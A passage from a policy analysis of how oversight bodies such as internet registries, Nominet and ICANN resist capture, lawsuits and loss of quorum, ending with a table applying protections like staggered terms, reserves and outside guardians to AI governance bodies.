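The fifth change created an electoral committee, which can exclude candidates even after the results are out, for problems that predate the results. APNIC calls the committee independent in its notice, but board members who aren't up for election choose its three to seven members. Candidates must accept its decisions as final and give up the right to sue it unless it acts in bad faith. If the committee acts honestly, these terms prevent the kind of lawsuits that crippled AFRINIC. But a board that wanted to keep its critics out could appoint a friendly committee, and the critics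 would have little recourse.

APNIC (2026) reported that in February 2026 members extended board terms from two years to three and limited directors to three terms in a row. Longer terms give an attacker fewer chances to win seats, but members have to wait longer to replace a poor director. The limit on consecutive terms partly makes up for that delay.

### The Nominet revolt

Nominet, a British company, runs the registry of internet names ending in .uk. Its members are mostly businesses that sell or manage those names, and members with more names have more votes. In 2021 a campaign led by Simon Blackler, who ran a web-hosting company, accused Nominet's leaders of raising prices and executive pay while giving less to good causes.

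British company law lets members who hold 5% of the votes demand a meeting, and a simple majority of the votes cast can remove a director. The campaigners used these rights to propose removing five directors, including the chair and the chief executive. The chief executive resigned the day before the 22 March meeting, where members approved the proposal with about 53% of the votes.

Both campaigns promised to rein in a registry's management, and both had supporters who would profit from the changes. Companies that sell .uk names, for example, benefit from lower wholesale prices. It is therefore hard to write a rule that distinguishes an honest revolt from a takeover by what the campaigners promise.

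Rules about who votes can better distinguish capture from a campaign by existing members. A waiting period for new members would have had little effect on the Nominet campaign, which relied mainly on existing ones. Identity checks would not have stopped members from casting their own votes, and a secret ballot might have helped any who feared the company. Disclosure would also have done the campaign little harm, because Blackler led it openly.

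A two-thirds rule, however, would have saved Nominet's directors, because only 53% of the votes were for removing them. APNIC's restrictions on candidates would not have prevented the removal. But if Nominet's board had chosen a committee with the power to exclude candidates, the board could have influenced who replaced the directors.

To guard against packing without entrenching its leaders, an oversight body could require a supermajority to change its basic rules but only a simple majority to remove directors. An attacker with a brief majority could still remove the board, so the body would also need a waiting period and checks on who is voting.

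### Rules against attacks

In the table, E marks entries based on a documented case, and R marks entries based on reasoning or invented figures. Most E entries come from one case in which other things changed at the same time.

| Rule | Packing with recruits | Bought or forged votes | A minority blocking decisions | Honest revolt by members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Stops last-minute recruits (R); paid attendees can outlast it, as at the IEEE (E) | Doesn't affect established members (R) | Delays new opponents (R) | Silences people who join because of the dispute (R) |
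| One vote per corporate group | Stops subsidiaries and staff, but not business partners (R) | Buyer must deal with separate companies (R) | The IEEE's 802.20 group finished its standard after adopting it (E) | Little effect (R) |
| Disclosure of who pays | Let the IEEE measure one company's share of the voters (E) | Works only if people tell the truth (R) | Identifies the blockers but doesn't stop them (R) | May expose small backers to retaliation (R) |
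| Proxy limits and identity checks | Little effect on recruits who vote in person (R) | AFRINIC's limit failed in June 2025; a proxy ban with identity checks produced a board in September (E) | Little effect (R) | Strict limits hurt distant members who can't vote online (R) |
| Secret ballot | Weakens control over recruits (R) | Makes votes dearer, unless receipts show the choice (R) | Makes it harder to buy no votes (R) | Protects critics (R) |
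| Balance rule | Limits one interest's share if the categories are honest (R) | Little effect (R) | A third of a committee can't block a two-thirds vote if everyone else attends and agrees (R) | Depends on who assigns the categories (R) |
| Supermajority | Raises the cost of passing a proposal (R) | Raises the cost of passing a proposal (R) | Makes blocking easier, as in the IEEE's ultra-wideband group (E) | Two-thirds would have defeated Nominet's members, given the actual vote (E) |
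| Selection by lot, with a limit per employer | Cut Huawei's seats from four to two in the IETF's 2026 draw (E) | Buyer can't know before the draw whom to pay (R) | One company can't break the IETF's quorum unless it hides affiliations (R) | Leaves no election in which to remove leaders (R) |

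## What keeps a body working when it is sued or has no board?

Voting rules protect an oversight body only while it can hold a vote. If a court halts the election, or too few directors remain to call one, the body needs rules about who may act for it, who pays its lawyers and who keeps its services running. The five regional internet registries have been working on such rules since November 2023, two months after a court put AFRINIC in receivership.

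### The registries' draft rules

The registries work together through the Number Resource Organization (NRO), and a council of their representatives, the ASO AC, drafted the rules. The rules would replace a 2001 policy that sets ten criteria for recognising a new registry but has no procedure for removing one, according to Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*. Each registry can have three people on the council. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Consultation Community Input Report* listed only one from AFRINIC in February 2026, so the region with the most experience of a failing registry had the least representation in the drafting.

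Version 3 of the ASO AC's *RIR Governance Document*, which the council finished in July 2026, requires every registry to have rules ensuring that no person, organisation or group of affiliated organisations can effectively control it. The ICANN Business Constituency had complained that version 2 did too little about indirect influence through affiliates or proxies. Version 3 kept the same definition of control, but that definition is broader than the complaint suggests. It covers the power to direct another organisation's part in running a registry, "whether through ownership, by contract, or otherwise". Someone with 800 powers of attorney would arguably have that power over 800 members. The weakness is instead that each registry chooses its own safeguards, and AFRINIC's limit of five proxies shows how easily a safeguard can fail.

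Registries must also offer an independent way to settle disputes, with timely and enforceable results. Version 3 extends access from members to anyone who holds addresses or has applied for them, so a registry could no longer object, as AFRINIC did, that its opponent isn't really a member. But no agreement can remove a court's power to grant interim orders, so an opponent could still seek the kind of injunction that Cloud Innovation won three times in 2021.

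To prepare for a breakdown, each registry must regularly share its records, data and systems with a temporary emergency operator, an organisation that can take over its services. The registry can call in the operator, for instance after a natural disaster, and so can ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries. The registry gets its services back once it can run them again.

The operator might have helped AFRINIC less than it seems, because it replaces a registry's services, not its board, and AFRINIC's services mostly kept running during the receivership. *Continuity Is Not Legitimacy*, an opinion article on CircleID, warns that internet institutions can keep operating while losing the legitimacy their authority depends on.

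A registry without a board would break a separate requirement that members elect most of the directors and that the board control the registry. ICANN, or an auditor it hires, would check this at least every five years. Between audits, ICANN can start a narrower compliance review on its own initiative or at the request of the other registries or enough members. A registry that fails gets a rehabilitation plan and time to carry it out. If it still fails, ICANN can withdraw its recognition, but only if two-thirds of the other registries support doing so.

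The thresholds for member petitions are awkward for a registry like AFRINIC. A review requires signatures from 15% of members or 1,000 members, whichever is fewer, and a proposal to remove the registry requires 25% or 2,000. With 2,430 members, AFRINIC would need 365 signatures for a review and 608 to propose removal. Only slightly more than 500 members voted in its September 2025 election, too few to propose removal even if they had all signed. One person holding 800 powers of attorney perhaps could have proposed it. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Consultation Status Report May 2026* (2026) defends the 25% threshold as "deliberately high" and adds that a petition that falls just short could still persuade ICANN or another registry to act.

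The draft also limits how often anyone can use these procedures. Each party can start at most two reviews of the same registry between audits, and a registry that passes a review on one issue cannot be reviewed on that issue again for a year. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026), which explains the changes, says the aim is to avoid paralysing a registry with "endless reviews". Mauritian courts had no comparable limit on applications for injunctions.

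### Why two-thirds replaced unanimity

The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025) required ICANN and every other registry to agree before an emergency operator could step in, so a single registry could have left another region without help. The council wanted a faster response in an emergency, and the rule now requires agreement from two-thirds of the other four registries, which means three. It therefore takes two registries to block the operator.

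It applied the same fraction to recognising and removing registries. During the debate on recognition, council members worried about conflicts of interest and about a registry being unable to give an opinion. AFRINIC could have been such a registry for three years. Under a strict unanimity rule, its paralysis could have stalled decisions about other regions.

The operator may serve for only 90 days at a time, because the council didn't want a temporary arrangement to become normal. The Business Constituency thought this was too short for a receivership or a registry with frozen accounts. But the same majority can renew the arrangement, and the draft sets no limit on renewals. It would have taken eight renewals to cover the two years between the appointment of AFRINIC's receiver and the election of its new board. Each time, ICANN and the other registries would have had to publish their reasons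 again, and two registries could have ended the arrangement too early.

Nobody may amend the rules while an emergency operator is at work or a proposal to remove a registry is pending. The NRO explains that people might otherwise make hasty changes or "water down requirements at difficult moments". Emmanuel Vitus had a similar worry about AFRINIC's bylaws. In CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test*, he recalls opposing an early rewrite because it "could turn emergency conditions into permanent design". By August 2026 he broadly supported AFRINIC's draft constitution.

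The ban also stops people from fixing faults in their rules that they discover during a crisis. It could be abused, since any registry, or a quarter of one registry's members, could freeze the rules for all five by proposing a removal. Even when no removal has been proposed, the ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* requires ICANN and all the registries to agree to an amendment, so a captured registry could veto reforms aimed at it.

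### Objections, and whether the rules are in force

Several commenters doubted that the document would bind anyone. They pointed out that the NRO isn't a legal entity and argued that only a contract could give the rules legal force. Without one, a registry's promise to hand over its services would mean little if a local judge ordered it to keep them, and even a contract could not override that order. The shared records help because another operator would already have a copy. But every registry must keep its headquarters in its own region, so a hostile party will always know which courts to use.

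Others feared that the existing registries would misuse their power, since they would judge one another and any new registry that might take some of their territory. One commenter expected "peer protection rather than accountability", and some wanted an independent panel to decide, with the registries only giving technical advice. Version 3 partly addresses this. If an existing registry would lose territory or significant revenue because of a new one, ICANN can disregard its objection after hearing its side. When the decision is whether to remove a registry, however, registries only have to disclose their interests, and an interested registry's opinion still counts.

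The rules were not in force as of the NRO's last published update, on 4 September 2026. The NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline* listed approval as "upcoming" in the last quarter of the year and left the method of approval to the NRO's executive council and ICANN. Existing registries would then have three years to meet any new obligations. In March, the ASO AC's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Update* (2026) still listed the audits, the emergency operator and the resources they would need as details to be worked out after adoption. The draft is therefore evidence of what people who watched AFRINIC fail think would help, but no registry has yet tried it in a crisis.

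### Keeping enough directors

Directors can stay in office until someone replaces them, which lawyers call holding over. Delaware law makes this the default for companies. Under such a rule, the Mauritian appeal judges could not have found that Benjamin Eshun's seat on AFRINIC's board had lapsed because no election was held.

Letting directors stay after their terms end until they are replaced gives those who expect to lose a reason to delay the vote. Ellen Weintraub's term on the US Federal Election Commission ended in 2007, but she was still serving in early 2025 because nobody had replaced her. In Delaware, any shareholder can ask a judge to order a company to hold an overdue annual meeting, and the shares represented there count as a quorum whatever the bylaws say. But letting directors stay doesn't help if they choose to leave. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum for nine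 months after a member resigned in 2019.

Staggered terms, under which only some seats come up at each election, also help a board keep its quorum for longer when a court blocks elections. For example, a board might have nine directors, a quorum of six, and a rule that directors leave when their terms end, even if no successor has been elected. If all nine terms end together and a court blocks the election, the board is empty at once. If three terms end each year, the board keeps its quorum through the first missed election and loses it at the second.

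Staggered elections also slow an attacker. When the industrial gas company Air Products tried to take over its competitor Airgas, it won all three seats up for election in 2010, but the other six directors still opposed the bid. It gave up the following February, after a judge let the board keep another takeover defence. APNIC's board was more exposed in 2023, when most of its elected seats were open at once. Staggering also makes honest members wait for a second election to replace a majority of the board, unless they can remove directors between elections, as Nominet's members could.

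If the quorum fails anyway, somebody needs limited authority to restore it. Britain's standard articles for private companies let a board below its quorum appoint more directors or call a shareholder meeting to do so. AFRINIC's four remaining directors could have used that power in 2023.

Someone would still have had to hire lawyers. AFRINIC's board had left future lawsuits to its chief executive, but that job was vacant. Domain Brief expects AFRINIC to fill it only in January 2027. An oversight body could name an officer and two deputies who may defend it in court even when it has no board.

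A fallback for when a body loses board members has to be in its founding rules. In late 2007 the US National Labor Relations Board, about to lose members, passed its powers to a smaller group. Two members then decided nearly 600 cases, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the law required at least three. A fallback also gives an attacker fewer people to win over. If two remaining directors can fill seven seats, they can choose the whole future board, so their appointees should serve only until the next election.

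### Paying for the defence

ICANN aims to keep at least a year's operating expenses in reserve, which a small association would find hard. The invented body with 300 members and a $2,500 annual fee collects $750,000 a year. Even if it saved all of that, it would need two years and eight months to build the $2 million reserve in the earlier cost model, and more than nine years to build the $7.2 million needed to make a campaign of lawsuits unprofitable. Members might reasonably object to their fees going to legal costs instead of standards work.

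Several bodies can pool money to keep any one of them running. The internet registries have pledged money to a joint stability fund, so an attacker has to outspend more than one of them. Money held elsewhere also stays available if a court freezes one body's bank account.

Insurance has the same advantage, because the insurer can pay the lawyers directly. But policies usually exclude disputes that began before the cover started, and an insurer may raise its price or refuse to renew after several claims. The Cult Awareness Network reportedly lost all its insurers while Scientologists were suing it. So insurance protects better against one large lawsuit than against a long series of them.

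Volunteers need their own protection from lawsuits. A 1997 US law shields unpaid volunteers at nonprofits from liability for ordinary carelessness, but a plaintiff can still sue and allege something worse. An indemnity, the body's promise to pay a volunteer's legal costs and damages, protects the volunteer until a judge decides whether the law applies. It matters most to academics and consumer representatives, who have no large employer to defend them and might otherwise leave the committee to people who have one.

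A promise to pay for volunteers' legal defence protects them only as far as the body can afford to keep it. The body can also end up paying to defend someone who did wrong, so it should be able to reclaim the money if a court finds that the volunteer acted in bad faith.

### Choosing a court or an arbitrator

An oversight body should choose its legal home before it has opponents. By the time AFRINIC might have wanted to leave Mauritius, Cloud Innovation was asking a judge to forbid the move. A good location has courts that decide quickly and rarely freeze an account after hearing only one side.

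The choice of where to incorporate can also protect bad directors. In 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had moved there from Delaware, adopted the 3% minimum, so only shareholders with billions of dollars of its stock can bring such a suit. Basing a body in one country also doesn't prevent lawsuits in another. The World Federation of Advertisers is based in Brussels, but X sued it in Texas.

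Members can instead agree to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision courts will normally enforce. RIPE NCC, the European internet registry, has an arbitration procedure for disputes with its members. ICANN has a comparable process for complaints about its own decisions. In 2010 a panel ruled against ICANN for rejecting the .xxx domain, about twenty months after the applicant filed the case. ICANN approved the domain the next year.

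An arbitrator might have settled whether Cloud Innovation had broken its contract, which no court had done sixteen months after AFRINIC's breach letter. But arbitration binds only those who agreed to it, usually requires both sides to pay the arbitrator, and leaves little chance to appeal. Hearings are often private, so other members may never learn that the board broke its rules. The Business Constituency also warned that a registry could design a biased system to hide misconduct, which is a good reason for version 3 to keep the courts involved.

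### Should the law make a body immune?

Governments can protect a body from most lawsuits by treaty or statute, as they do for many international organisations. Full immunity would have prevented Cloud Innovation from freezing AFRINIC's accounts, claiming $1.8 billion or asking a judge to wind it up.

Cloud Innovation also could not have challenged AFRINIC's attempt to take away its addresses. A judge found that AFRINIC had disobeyed a court order during that attempt, so the company's complaint had some substance. Cloud Innovation's Lu Heng still presents the dispute as being about members' rights and the accountability of registry managers in CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*. Lu has an obvious interest in that view, but a judge should be able to test claims like his.

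Immunity would also have kept other people out of court. Eshun asked a judge to appoint enough directors to restore the quorum, and Tanzanian internet providers challenged the June 2025 voters' list. A court could not have ordered the election that finally gave AFRINIC a board. If a body's elections have stopped, immunity could leave it permanently unable to act.

Immunity can block claims by people outside an organisation, as a US case shows. Fishermen and farmers in India sued the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, over pollution from a power station it had helped to finance. The corporation's own watchdog had criticised its supervision of the project but had no power to award compensation. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that international organisations like the corporation have only the limited immunity of foreign governments. The fishermen and farmers still lost,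 because lower courts found that this limited immunity covered their case.

Narrower protection is easier to defend. A 2004 US law limits antitrust liability to actual damages, rather than triple damages, for standards organisations that notify the government. It doesn't cover the companies taking part, so a company that packed a meeting as Allied did would still face triple damages. AFRINIC's status as a "declared company" also gives narrow protection, since it blocks liquidation but leaves members free to sue.

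An AI oversight body can't work without its records, its legal existence, and enough money for salaries and lawyers, so it could ask for these to be protected. Courts could still review its decisions and order elections. An opponent could keep suing, but would find it much harder to close the body before a judge had ruled.

### Outside guardians

An attorney general or a judge can rescue a body whose board is missing or captured, and people who pack its membership can't outvote them. But attorneys general and judges have their own politics. Letitia James called the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in New York, a "terrorist organization" while running for state attorney general. In 2020 she sued to dissolve it. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022, but two years later a jury found that the group's longtime leader had misused its money and owed it more than $4 million.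 The lawsuit exposed real misconduct even though James was plainly hostile to the group, but it took three and a half years to reach that verdict, and a friendlier attorney general might never have brought it.

Judges are usually further from party politics, but they act only when someone brings a case, and the case has to wait to be heard, as AFRINIC's members found while they waited for an election. A court's help can also continue after it is no longer needed. In October 2026, more than a year after AFRINIC's members elected a board, CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa’s Internet Resources?* still called for an orderly end to the receivership.

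A guardian can act faster if its job is small and starts automatically. Investors and governments often take their disputes to ICSID, an arbitration centre at the World Bank. If one side hasn't agreed to a tribunal within 90 days, the other can ask the centre's chair, who is also the World Bank's president, to fill the empty places. Neither side can stop the case by refusing to choose arbitrators, as the United States stopped appeals at the World Trade Organization. Anthropic's trust could use a similar rule for seats that stay empty. The drawback is that anyone who wanted to influence the trust could then try to influence the person who fills its seats.

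The table shows how well each protection would suit the four kinds of AI body. These are judgements based on the cases above, since none of the four has been through a crisis like AFRINIC's.

| Protection | Standards committee | Safety institute | Lab's controlling nonprofit or trust | Industry forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding over | Useful for the chair | Useful for a director with a fixed term | Useful, with a deadline for filling seats | Little need, because firms can send new representatives |
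| Staggered terms | Little effect, because countries vote | Only for a commission with several members | Good fit, because it slows a takeover | Little effect if each firm picks its own director |
| Fallback decision-maker | The parent organisations' boards | A deputy named in law | An outsider who fills seats left empty too long | The executive director, for routine work and lawsuits |
| Reserve and insurance | Best held by the parent organisations | Little need, because the state pays | Good fit, if the lab can't withhold the money | Good fit, if firms pay in advance and can't reclaim it on leaving |
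| Indemnity | Good fit, especially for independent experts | The state usually protects its staff | Needed by directors who may have to oppose the lab | Useful for outside advisers |
| Choice of jurisdiction | Limited, because it follows the parent organisations | None | Useful, but a move could weaken public supervision | Useful, though firms can be sued elsewhere |
| Arbitration | Suits complaints about procedure | Poor fit | Poor fit, because the public has signed no contract | Good fit for disputes between members |
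| Immunity | A limit on damages, not full immunity | Already has some as part of the state | Poor fit, because it could block the attorney general | Narrow antitrust protection for sharing safety research |
| Outside guardian | A public authority that can write the standard if the committee stalls | The legislature and public auditors | An attorney general, plus someone else with the right to sue | Competition authorities, for antitrust questions only |
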